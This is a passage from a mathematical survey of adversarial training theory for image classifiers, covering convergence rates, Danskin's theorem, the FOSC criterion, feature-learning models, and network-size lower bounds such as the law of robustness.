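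The evidence on real images is encouraging but less direct. In the 2024 paper, networks trained to classify MNIST digits as even or odd became more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks as $q$ increased. Their clean accuracy was also slightly better than that of ReLU networks. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Results were similar on Caltech256, whose 256 object categories Min and Vidal merged into ten groups, using image features from a pre-trained network. The exponent cannot be raised indefinitely, because the neurons' outputs and gradients would eventually vanish at almost every input.

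### Two neurons and two examples

Even when the limit of training is robust, reaching it may take too long. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study this in about the smallest possible case. The inputs are the numbers $-1$ and $1$, with labels equal to the inputs, and the network is

$$f(x)=\sigma(w_1x+b_1)-\sigma(w_2x+b_2).$$

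Training uses the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$. The best decision boundary is at 0, with a robustness margin of 1. Gradient flow converges in direction to $w_1=b_1=b_2=\tfrac12$ and $w_2=-\tfrac12$, which gives $f(x)=x$ between the two examples and so puts the boundary at 0.

Gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta\le0.5$ also reaches the best margin in the limit. But for almost every start from which the loss is already below 0.5, the shortfall after $t$ steps is of order $1/\ln t$, no more and no less. The update rules show where the logarithm comes from. After an initial phase, the first neuron is on only at $x=1$ and the second only at $x=-1$. Each step then adds the same amount, $\tfrac\eta2e^{-(w_1+b_1)}$, to $w_1$ and to $b_1$. Their sum grows like $\ln(\eta t)$, because the steps shrink exponentially as the sum grows, and their difference $w_1-b_1$ never changes. In the second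 neuron, $b_2-w_2$ grows in the same way and $w_2+b_2$ stays constant. The decision boundary is therefore at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}\ \approx\ \frac{\tfrac12\,(w_1-b_1+w_2+b_2)}{\ln(\eta t)},$$

where the numerator depends only on constants from this phase. Training never corrects the initial imbalance between the neurons. It only makes the imbalance smaller relative to the growing weights.

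Halving the shortfall requires doubling $\ln t$, which means squaring the number of steps. If the numerator is 0.5 and $\eta=0.05$, reaching a shortfall of 5% takes up to about 440,000 steps, and reaching 2.5% takes up to about 10 billion. The same calculation applies to gradient flow, with continuous time in place of $\eta t$, so discrete steps do not cause the slowness.

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with a standard random initialisation and biases of zero. The network learned to classify both examples in 2,368 of them, and the numerator settled as predicted every time. It exceeded 1 in about a tenth of these successful runs. In the runs where it exceeded 1, a shortfall of 1% would require weights of around 100 and roughly $e^{100}$ steps.

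In this example, gradient descent is extremely slow to perfect the margin but often quick to reach a good one. Their formula for the numerator's distribution gives a median of about 0.38, so a typical successful run is within about 5% of the best margin after 20,000 steps. To rule out that a nearly optimal margin is easy to reach, they also prove an explicit lower bound on the shortfall for certain starting points, but that bound is at most 2.4% and falls as training continues.

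Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that if training is this slow in the simplest network, it is unlikely to be faster in large ones, and that the same pair of neurons could appear inside a larger network. One part of the argument does generalise. With an exponential or logistic loss and a fixed step size, any error that only growing weights can dilute will fade slowly, because gradients shrink exponentially as the outputs grow. Earlier work had already found the $1/\ln t$ rate for linear classifiers.

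It is less clear whether larger networks have such an error, or whether it is large. In the two-neuron network, with biases starting at zero, the numerator is proportional to the starting weights, so making those weights ten times smaller would make the numerator ten times smaller. In a wide network, the imbalances of many neurons might partly cancel, or later neurons might correct the boundary. The theorem does not cover these cases, and a lower bound for two neurons does not necessarily apply to a network that contains them. The loss matters too. With the squared loss, the weights do not have to grow forever, and Min and Vidal's 2025 theorem gives nearly optimal robustness after a time that grows only logarithmically as the clusters tighten. For linear classifiers, scaling the step size by the loss improves the rate from $1/\ln t$ to $1/t$, but nobody has shown that this is safe in ReLU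 networks, where a step that is too long can permanently switch neurons off.

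## Convergence results outside the near-start setting

Gao and colleagues could prove convergence because the loss is almost convex in the weights near their random starting values. When the weights move further, a proof needs some other assumption. Some researchers assume that the attacker's problem is easy, which lets them bound the gradient of the robust loss. Others study linear models or data with a few planted features, where theorems can also cover examples outside the training set.

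### Danskin's theorem

For one training example, let $\Phi(W,\delta)$ be the loss at weights $W$ after the attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, and let $\varphi(W)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\Phi(W,\delta)$. The robust loss is the average of $\varphi$ over the training examples. Lowering it requires knowing how $\varphi$ changes with $W$, even though the worst perturbation also changes with $W$.

John Danskin solved this problem in 1966. Suppose that $\Phi$ is differentiable in $W$ and that its gradient is continuous. Let $D(W)$ be the set of worst perturbations, which has several members if there is a tie. Then the rate at which $\varphi$ changes along a direction $h$ is

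$$\varphi'(W;h)=\max_{\delta\in D(W)}\ h\cdot\nabla_W\Phi(W,\delta).$$

Over a short enough step, perturbations with a lower loss do not affect the maximum. Among those tied for the highest loss, the perturbation whose loss rises fastest along $h$ determines the new maximum. If there is only one worst perturbation, $\varphi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of $\Phi$ with that perturbation held fixed. Adversarial training uses this gradient when its attack finds the worst perturbation.

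Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in an appendix. Their Corollary A.2 states that if the gradient $g$ at any one of the worst perturbations is not zero, then $-g$ is a descent direction for $\varphi$. They prove that $\varphi$ rises along $g$ at a rate of at least $\|g\|^2$, and infer that it falls along $-g$. This inference is valid for differentiable functions, but Danskin's theorem gives only a one-sided rate of change, and where several perturbations tie for worst, $\varphi$ can have a kink from which it rises along both $g$ and $-g$.

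Cevher's (2023) *Mathematics of Data* lecture gives the simplest case. If $\Phi(w,\delta)=w\delta$ and $\delta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, then the maximum over $\delta$ is $\varphi(w)=|w|$. At $w=0$, every $\delta$ attains this maximum. The gradient with respect to $w$ at $\delta=1$ is $1$, so following the corollary means decreasing $w$, which increases $|w|$.

In this case $w=0$ is already the best weight, but the corollary can also fail when improvement is possible. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the robust loss whatever the learning rate. The same happens with two weights and two tied perturbations whose losses are linear in the weights, with gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. A step of $-\eta(1,2)$ lowers the first loss by $5\eta$ but raises the second by $\eta$,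 so the maximum rises by $\eta$. A step of $-\eta(1,-1)$ also raises the maximum by $\eta$. Yet a step of $-\eta(1,0)$ would lower both losses by $\eta$.

### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), collects several adversarial examples and combines their gradients. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out, for gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$ it finds the shortest weighted average,

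$$p=\sum_{j=1}^M\alpha_jg_j,\qquad \alpha_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_j=1,$$

and steps along $-p$. Because $p$ is the shortest such average, $p\cdot g_j\ge\|p\|^2$ for every $j$. A short step therefore lowers all $M$ losses, unless $p$ is zero. In the example above, weights of ⅓ and ⅔ give $p=(1,0)$.

Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10 using networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using the other examples in the batch. They found that DDi made these networks robust faster than PGD did in the early stages of training, and that training was more stable. With ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this.

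Exact ties may be rare, but a training step has a finite length, so it can cross a nearby kink. Cevher shows in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* that attacks from different starting points find clearly different perturbations of the same image with similar losses, so near-ties seem common.

In his lecture, Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The two-weight example suggests a reason. After the first step raises the robust loss by $\eta$, the attack returns the other perturbation, and the next two steps use its gradient. Over the three steps, the weights move by $-\eta(3,0)$, the same as under three steps of DDi. A single step can therefore raise the loss while bringing the weights closer to a good solution. Gao and colleagues' proof relies on the same fact, but it also needs near-convexity, which is not guaranteed far from the start.

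An attack that misses the worst point causes a different problem. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies if one shrinks the attacker's set until the local maximum that PGD found is the true maximum. At best, this shows progress against perturbations in the smaller set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" to inexact attacks. For non-smooth losses, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a suboptimal perturbation can give a zero gradient, which stops training.

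### Measuring how far the attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how close an attack is to a local maximum. Suppose an $\ell_\infty$ attack has moved $x$ to $x'$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x'$. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

$$c(x')=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\rho}(z-x')\cdot g=\rho\|g\|_1-(x'-x)\cdot g .$$

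This is the further gain that a linear approximation predicts if the attacker moves from $x'$ to the best point in the ball. It is zero if the gradient is zero or if the attacker has already pushed every coordinate to its limit in the direction of the gradient's sign.

FOSC also depends on the size of the gradient. At the original input it equals $\rho\|g\|_1$, which is FGSM's predicted gain, so a network with a very flat loss has a low FOSC even before any attack. Differences in FOSC between networks, or between stages of training, may therefore reflect gradient size rather than how well the attack has converged.

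Within a single network, FOSC tracked attack strength well. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and sorted the attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC. As FOSC decreased, the network's accuracy fell and its loss rose, both roughly linearly. They also trained networks with different PGD step sizes. The most robust networks had FOSC values concentrated near zero, while the loss distributions were almost identical across these networks.

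FOSC was lowest early in training, which they took as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks. A flat loss at that stage could also explain the low values. But replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved the final robustness. They therefore designed a "dynamic" training schedule that stops each attack once its FOSC falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and reaches zero by epoch 100 of 120. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that maximises a different loss.

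| | Clean images | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, standard adversarial training | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Eight layers, dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide residual network, standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide residual network, dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The improvement was 2 to 3 percentage points against PGD but at most 1 point against C&W. On MNIST, it was below 1 point for both attacks.

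### A bound on the gradient

Their theorem assumes that the attack always reaches a FOSC of at most $\tau$. It also makes three assumptions about the loss:

- The gradients are Lipschitz. Let $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ limit how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the weights and the input move, and let $\Lambda_3$ limit how fast the gradient with respect to the input changes as the weights move.
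- Within each perturbation ball, the loss is strongly concave in the input, with curvature at least $\mu$.
- The random choice of a training batch adds noise of variance at most $s^2$ to the gradient.

Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the initial robust loss exceeds its minimum. With a suitable step size and enough steps $T$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla L_*(W_t)\|^2\ \le\ 4s\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2\Lambda_2^2\,\tau}{\mu},\qquad \Lambda=\Lambda_1+\frac{\Lambda_2\Lambda_3}{\mu}.$$

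The result depends on strong concavity, which makes the worst perturbation unique, so Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient. Strong concavity also ensures that when the weights move by a distance $r$, the worst perturbation moves by at most $\Lambda_3r/\mu$, which explains the second term in $\Lambda$. It also places any perturbation with FOSC at most $\tau$ within $\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$ of the worst one, so the resulting error in the weight gradient is at most $\Lambda_2\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$. The last term of the bound is twice the square of this maximum error and does not shrink with more training.

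The theorem bounds the gradient of the robust training loss without requiring a particular width or data distribution. However, a small gradient does not imply a low loss, and the bound does not cover new examples. With a perfect attack, halving the gradient's typical length takes 16 times as many steps.

The concavity assumption is also false for ReLU networks with the usual losses. In any region where no neuron switches on or off, the output is linear in the input, and the logistic or cross-entropy loss of a linear function is convex. Every perturbation ball contains such a region, so the loss cannot be strongly concave throughout the ball. Wang, Ma and colleagues justify the assumption by a connection to distributionally robust optimisation, where a penalty on the distance from the original input can make the objective strongly concave, but a fixed perturbation ball has no such penalty.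 They justify the smoothness assumption with results on overparameterised networks, and the proofs of those results keep the weights near their starting values.

Some restriction on the loss is probably unavoidable. Cevher quotes a result that deciding whether even an approximate solution exists is NP-hard for general smooth min-max problems.

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$, a formula gives the worst perturbation. An $\ell_2$ attacker can reduce $y\,w\cdot x$ by exactly $\rho\|w\|_2$, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker by $\rho\|w\|_1$. The robust training loss is therefore

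$$L_*(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\rho\|w\|\big),$$

with the corresponding norm of $w$. Here $\ell$ is a decreasing convex function such as $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. The expression inside the brackets is concave in $w$, so $L_*$ is convex and every stationary point is a global minimum. In this setting, convergence to a stationary point does guarantee the lowest possible robust training loss.

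Suppose the data are separable, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest $\ell_2$ robustness margin that any linear classifier achieves. If $\rho<\Gamma$, the robust loss can approach zero, and the weights $w$ grow without limit, as in ordinary training. An $\ell_2$ attack subtracts the same $\rho$ from every distance to the boundary, so it does not change which direction of $w$ has the largest margin. Adversarial and ordinary training therefore converge to the same classifier. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, see this as a weakness of linear theories, because such theories do not reproduce the fragility of ordinarily trained networks.

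Adversarial training can still get there much faster. Take one example at $\Gamma v$ with label $+1$ and one at $-\Gamma v$ with label $-1$, where $v$ has length 1, and use the exponential loss $e^{-z}$. In ordinary training, the angle between $w$ and $v$ shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, for the same reason as the error in the two-neuron network. The term $-\rho\|w\|_2$ actively reduces the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. Solving the gradient-flow equations for large $t$ gives an angle proportional to

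$$(\ln t)^{-\Gamma/(\Gamma-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.9\,\Gamma$, the exponent is $-10$, so halving the angle means raising the training time to the power 1.07 instead of squaring it.

Training against an $\ell_\infty$ attack changes the final classifier. Suppose each input, multiplied by its label, equals the same vector $x$, which has one coordinate equal to 1 and 100 coordinates equal to 0.2. Ordinary training makes $w$ proportional to $x$, so the weak coordinates together outweigh the strong one, and the classifier resists $\ell_\infty$ attacks only up to a radius of $5/21\approx0.24$. Adversarial training with $\rho=0.25$ favours weights proportional to $\max(x_j-\rho,0)$. These weights are zero on the weak coordinates, and the resulting classifier resists attacks up to a radius of 1.

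*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noisy Labels* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) bounds the robust test error when labels are noisy and no classifier is perfect. A halfspace is the region on one side of a linear classifier's boundary. Let OPT be the lowest robust test error of any halfspace. For $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarial training with the logistic loss reaches an error of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$, up to logarithmic factors. If OPT is 1%, the square root is 10%. A non-convex sigmoidal loss improves the bound to order OPT because it limits how much a single mislabelled example can affect the weights. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the improved bound has an extra factor of $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This factor is about 7.4 for CIFAR-10. The data distribution must not concentrate too much probability near any halfspace's boundary. Isotropic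 log-concave distributions, including the standard normal, meet this condition.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora move from linear models to two-layer networks but still assume linearly separable data. Their bound on the number of adversarial training steps holds for any width and any initialisation.

The attack maximises the reflected loss $-\ell(-z)$ instead of $\ell(z)$, where $z=yf$. When the network is confidently correct, $z$ is large and the logistic loss is almost flat, so a plain gradient step barely changes the input. The reflected loss has a slope close to $-1$ there. With several classes, maximising cross-entropy can also favour the wrong perturbation. In an example from Cevher's lecture, one attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.26 and the other three with about 0.25 each, while another gives the correct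 class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The first attack has the higher cross-entropy, but only the second causes an error.

### Removing small dense components

Theories of feature learning describe how the weights align with patterns in the data. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2022) uses a sparse coding model, where each input is a combination of a few active patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise. The label depends on which patterns are active.

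Allen-Zhu and Li, in "Feature Purification", prove that when a two-layer ReLU network is trained in the ordinary way, its neurons learn individual patterns but also pick up a small mixture of many others. Suppose there are 10,000 perpendicular patterns of length 1, and each neuron contains its own pattern plus 0.001 times each of the others, with signs that all neurons share. On an input with ten active patterns of size 1, the mixture typically adds only about 0.003 to a neuron's response. But an attacker who spreads a perturbation of length 0.5 evenly over all the patterns, with matching signs, can shift every neuron by 0.05 through the mixture. If each neuron contained only its own pattern, the same perturbation would shift it by only 0.005, which the neuron's threshold can block.

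According to their theorem, adversarial training removes most of this mixture. The trained network then resists any perturbation of a given radius on new examples, even if training used a one-step gradient attack. Ordinary training leaves the network vulnerable at the same radius. For this data model, the theorem therefore gives the guarantee Gao and colleagues were looking for, which covers a wider family of attacks. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed similar changes in the weights of practical networks.

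Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that, on their data, linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's tangent kernel cannot resist perturbations of this radius, whatever the training method. This result is about new examples, so it doesn't contradict the kernel assumption of Gao and colleagues, which is about a finite training set.

### Strong sparse features and weak dense ones

Li and Li put fragile features in the data, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's model the fragility comes from the weights. Each input consists of several patches, and each class $j$ has a robust feature $u_j$ and a fragile feature $v_j$. Each feature is a unit vector along its own coordinate axis. A patch of an input with label $y$ is either $\alpha u_y$ plus noise or $\beta v_y$ plus noise. Robust features are much stronger ($\alpha\gg\beta$) but appear in few patches. In an image of a cat, a robust feature might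 be an ear, and a fragile one a faint texture across the whole picture.

The second assumption is that for some constant power of at least 3, the sum of $\beta$ to that power over the fragile patches is much larger than the corresponding sum of $\alpha$ over the robust ones. The power matters because of the activation. Li and Li train a two-layer convolutional network whose activation is cubic for small positive inputs and linear for larger ones. Let $a$ and $b$ be a filter's components along the robust and the fragile feature. While the outputs are small, gradient descent makes them grow approximately as

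$$\dot a\ \propto\ \Big(\sum\alpha^3\Big)a^2,\qquad \dot b\ \propto\ \Big(\sum\beta^3\Big)b^2 .$$

In a scaled-down example with one robust patch with $\alpha=3$ and 100 fragile patches with $\beta=1$, the sums are 27 and 100. If both components start equal, $a$ has grown by only 37% by the time $b$ shoots up. The network then classifies the training examples through the fragile feature, and little gradient remains to strengthen the robust one.

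Li and Li choose an $\ell_\infty$ radius of the same order as $\beta$. If the attacker can lower every coordinate by 0.9 in this example, the robust patch keeps a strength of 2.1 while each fragile patch keeps 0.1. The sums become 9.3 and 0.1, so the robust feature now grows much faster.

Li and Li prove that ordinary training mainly learns the fragile features, whereas adversarial training with a one-step attack suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. The proof requires polynomially many training examples in the patch dimension $d$ and a width of only a power of $\log d$, far below the widths in near-start proofs. Because all inputs of a class share the same features, the results apply to new examples from this distribution. The results do not bound the robust test error on natural images, where features overlap and an attacker cannot cancel each one separately. Li and Li report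 that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the street-number dataset SVHN agree with the theory.

In this mechanism, the fragile features are weak enough for an attacker to erase or replace, even if the network learns them perfectly. The mechanism therefore does not depend on how the network combines features, unlike the averaging of cluster centres.

### Exact learning curves in high dimension

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, computes the course of training instead of an upper bound. The theory covers single-index models, such as linear and logistic regression, whose prediction depends on the input only through $w\cdot x$. Inputs come from two normally distributed classes. Each training step uses a new example, and the number of steps is proportional to the dimension $d$.

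In this setting, the $\ell_2$ attacker only has to choose the change in $w\cdot x$, a single number between $-\rho\|w\|$ and $\rho\|w\|$, and Sabelli solves this problem exactly. As $d$ grows, the random learning curve concentrates around the solution of a system of differential equations, which predicts the robust loss on new examples and the distance to the best weights. The system also covers large learning rates, whereas an earlier approximation required the rate to approach zero. In simulations of linear and logistic regression, the learning curves converge to the predicted ones as $d$ increases.

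Linear regression with one class shows how the attack changes training. Suppose the labels are exactly $w_*\cdot x$ for some fixed $w_*$, and the inputs are normal with mean zero. If the ordinary error is $r=(w-w_*)\cdot x$, the worst attack raises its size to $|r|+\rho\|w\|$. With $R=\tfrac12\mathbb E[r^2]$, the expected robust loss is

$$R+2\rho\|w\|\sqrt{R/\pi}+\tfrac12\rho^2\|w\|^2,$$

and its gradient is

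$$\Big(1+\frac{\rho\|w\|}{\sqrt{\pi R}}\Big)\nabla R+\Big(\rho^2+\frac{2\rho}{\|w\|}\sqrt{\frac R\pi}\Big)w .$$

The first bracket increases the learning rate, and the second acts as a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both depend on the state of training only through the ratio $\|w\|/\sqrt{2R}$, which Sabelli identifies as the key quantity. If this ratio converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression whose penalty depends on the ratio's limit.

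Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights. In ordinary regression without label noise, every example's error vanishes at $w_*$, so the steps become less noisy as training approaches the solution. Under attack, each example still has an error of at least $\rho\|w\|$, so the steps remain noisy and the learning rate has to adapt. Choosing the rate that gives the largest immediate drop in robust loss can be worse than choosing the one that brings the weights closer to the optimum, particularly if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

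The conditions of Danskin's theorem limit this analysis too. At $w=0$ every perturbation has the same effect, so the robust loss can be non-differentiable there. Sabelli therefore starts from non-zero weights and follows training only until the theorem's conditions first fail.

If the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables, one can minimise the expected robust loss by hand. The best weights are exactly $w_*$ for any radius below $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. They shrink as the radius increases further, and from $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ onwards the best predictor outputs zero for every input. The inputs have norm about $\sqrt d$, so for $d=3{,}072$ the two thresholds are 1.4% and 2.3% of the input's norm. Random networks are fragile on the same $1/\sqrt d$ scale, but here the limit applies even to the most robust linear predictor.

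## How large a network must be to fit data robustly

The widths in the convergence proofs are sufficient, but smaller networks might do just as well. Lower bounds on size show what robust fitting requires. Gao and colleagues proved an early one in terms of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them $+1$ or $-1$, it contains a function that gives exactly those labels. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can separate the corners of a triangle under any labelling but cannot do this for any set of four points.

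A class of functions can fit any $n$ well-separated examples robustly if, for any $n$ points in $d$ dimensions that are more than $2\rho$ apart and any labels, it contains a function that gives the right label throughout the ball of radius $\rho$ around each point. Theorem 6.1 shows that such a class has VC dimension at least $\lfloor n/2\rfloor d$. Plain fitting, which requires the right label only at the $n$ points, needs a far smaller VC dimension. Some four-layer networks with order $n$ parameters can fit any $n$ points, and their VC dimension is at most of order $n\log n$.

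For CIFAR-10, where $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, the robust bound is 76.8 million. With the natural logarithm and a hidden constant of 1, $n\log n$ is about 541,000, which is 142 times smaller.

### Two balls for every d points

The proof constructs a set of $\lfloor n/2\rfloor d$ points that any such class must shatter. The points form $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ clusters whose centres lie on a line, $6\rho$ apart. The cluster around each centre $c$ consists of the $d$ points $c+se_j$, where $e_j$ is the unit vector along axis $j$ and $s$ is small.

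Now choose any labels $y_1,\dots,y_d$ for the points of one cluster, and let $u=(y_1,\dots,y_d)/\sqrt d$, a vector of length 1. Since $u\cdot(se_j)=sy_j/\sqrt d$, the plane through $c$ perpendicular to $u$ has all the positive points on one side and all the negative points on the other. Gao and colleagues show that if $s$ is small enough, a ball of radius $\rho$ on each side can contain all the points there. An explicit choice is to centre the balls at $c+\rho u$ and $c-\rho u$. The squared distance from a positive point to the first centre is

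$$\|se_j-\rho u\|^2=\rho^2-\frac{2s\rho}{\sqrt d}+s^2,$$

which is below $\rho^2$ whenever $s<2\rho/\sqrt d$. The same holds for the negative points and the second centre. The two balls touch at $c$, but the inequality is strict, so there is room to move them slightly apart.

The centres of all these balls serve as training examples. There are at most $n$ of them, and any two are more than $2\rho$ apart, so the class must contain a function that is $+1$ on every positive ball and $-1$ on every negative one. This function gives all $\lfloor n/2\rfloor d$ points their chosen labels. Since the labels were arbitrary, the class shatters the set.

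With $s=\rho/\sqrt d$ and CIFAR-10's dimension, each point is 1.8% of the perturbation radius from its cluster centre, so points with opposite labels are deep inside each other's perturbation balls. This is not a contradiction, because the points are never training examples. The training examples are the centres of the balls, which move when the labels change. Two examples are enough to fix $d$ labels, which produces the factor $d$ in the bound.

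### What the capacity bound leaves open

The theorem applies to function classes that can robustly fit every well-separated dataset. A class whose only member is a function robust on CIFAR-10 has VC dimension 0, so the bound does not imply that CIFAR-10 needs a large network. The bound also relies on balls that almost touch, whereas CIFAR-10 images of different classes are several attack radii apart.

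The bound also does not determine the width on its own. A ReLU network with $p$ parameters and $H$ layers has a VC dimension of at most order $Hp\log p$. A two-layer network of width $m$ has about $md$ parameters, so the theorem requires $m$ to be of order $n$, up to a logarithm, and the factor $d$ disappears because every neuron has $d$ weights. In a deeper network, extra layers can replace width. If the depth is unrestricted, the VC dimension can be as large as order $p^2$, and the theorem requires only $p\gtrsim\sqrt{nd}$, or about 12,400 parameters in the example.

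### Robust memorisation

The required size also depends on how close the perturbation balls come to touching. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measure this with a ratio $r$, the perturbation radius divided by half the smallest distance between examples with different labels. At $r=1$, the closest balls with different labels touch. They study robust memorisation, which requires a network architecture to have, for every dataset with a given $r$, weights that classify every point in every ball correctly.

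They do prove that, for some datasets, the first hidden layer must have at least $r^2\min(n-1,d)$ neurons. Suppose the origin has one label and the $d$ vectors $e_j$ have the other, so that $\rho=r/2$. Let $M$ be the first layer's weight matrix, with $m$ rows. If a vector $v$ in the null space of $M$ lies within $2\rho$ of some $e_j$, the attacker can move $e_j$ and the origin by at most $\rho$ each so that they differ by exactly $v$. The first layer then gives the same output for both, so the network gives them the same label. Every $e_j$ must therefore be at least $2\rho=r$ from the null space. The squared distances from the $e_j$ to the null space add up to the rank of $M$, which is at most $m$, so at least one squared distance is at most $m/d$. Hence $r^2\le m/d$, which gives $m\ge r^2d$.

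A random projection shows that the width need not be much larger. Projecting the inputs onto $k$ dimensions multiplies the distances between them by about $\sqrt{k/d}$, but the perturbation balls keep their radius. Kim and colleagues prove that some projection keeps the balls apart as long as $r\le\tfrac25\sqrt{k/d}$, so a $k$ of order $\max(r^2d,\log n)$ is enough. When there are more examples than dimensions, the necessary and sufficient widths agree up to logarithmic factors.

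The number of parameters is less certain. The table evaluates their bounds for $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, with all constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Ratio $r$ | Parameters necessary | Parameters sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| $0.003$ | 3,400 | 23,000 |
| $1/3$ | 1.05 million | 5.8 billion |
| $0.9$ | 7.6 million | 310 billion |

In the first row, robustness needs no extra parameters, since plain memorisation also takes about $\sqrt n$ parameters plus the $d$ weights that connect the inputs. But this holds only for $r$ up to $1/(5n\sqrt d)$, about $7\times10^{-8}$ here, far too small to matter in practice. In the second row, the network may be wrong on an arbitrarily small share of each ball, and an attacker who searches for the worst point might find an error there. At $r=1/3$, the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 5,000.

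### The law of robustness

Another approach is to measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the network's output anywhere. If the output at a training example is $\pm1$ and the Lipschitz constant is $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, no perturbation shorter than $1/\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ can change the sign. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that small networks that fit noisy data must have a large Lipschitz constant. Let $\nu$ be the average variance of the label given the input, which is the lowest squared error any predictor can achieve on fresh examples. With high probability over the training data, every function $f$ in a class with $p$ parameters satisfies

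$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(f(x_i)-y_i)^2\le\nu-\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\tau}{\sqrt\nu}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The labels are noisy ($\nu>0$), and $f$ fits them better than the noise level by a margin $\tau$. Without noise, the class might contain a smooth function that is always right.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. On inputs of length about 1, this means that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 rarely differs from its average by much more than $1/\sqrt d$. Normal distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere qualify, and so do mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions.
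- The parameters are at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$, and the function changes at a bounded rate as they change.

The case of random $\pm1$ labels explains the square root. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$, isoperimetry implies that either the set of inputs where it is close to $+1$ or the set where it is close to $-1$ has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. To fit all $n$ labels, the function needs every example with the corresponding label, roughly half of the total, to lie in that set. This happens with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. For a class of $N$ functions, the probability that at least one fits is therefore at most about $Ne^{-nd/L^2}$. A fine grid over $p$ bounded parameters gives a class with $\log N$ of order $p$, up to logarithms, so a fit is very unlikely unless $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

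With $n=50{,}000$, $d=3{,}072$ and constants and logarithms set to 1, a network with one parameter per example has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. This guarantees robustness only to perturbations of up to 1.8% of the input's norm, the same $1/\sqrt d$ scale at which random networks are vulnerable. Reducing the constant to 1 takes $nd$ parameters, or 154 million. The usual CIFAR-10 attack radius is about 6% of the input's norm, so a guarantee at that radius needs a Lipschitz constant of about 16, which the formula allows with roughly 600,000 parameters. The law may therefore require far fewer than $nd$ parameters at practical radii.

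No general argument could improve the rate much. A sum of one smooth bump per training example, similar to the function Zhang and colleagues used, fits well-separated data with $n(d+1)$ parameters and a bounded Lipschitz constant. Projecting the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions first gives the rest of the trade-off curve. The law still applies to a small network distilled from a large one, but not to a network whose training stops at the noise level, because it covers only functions that fit the noise.

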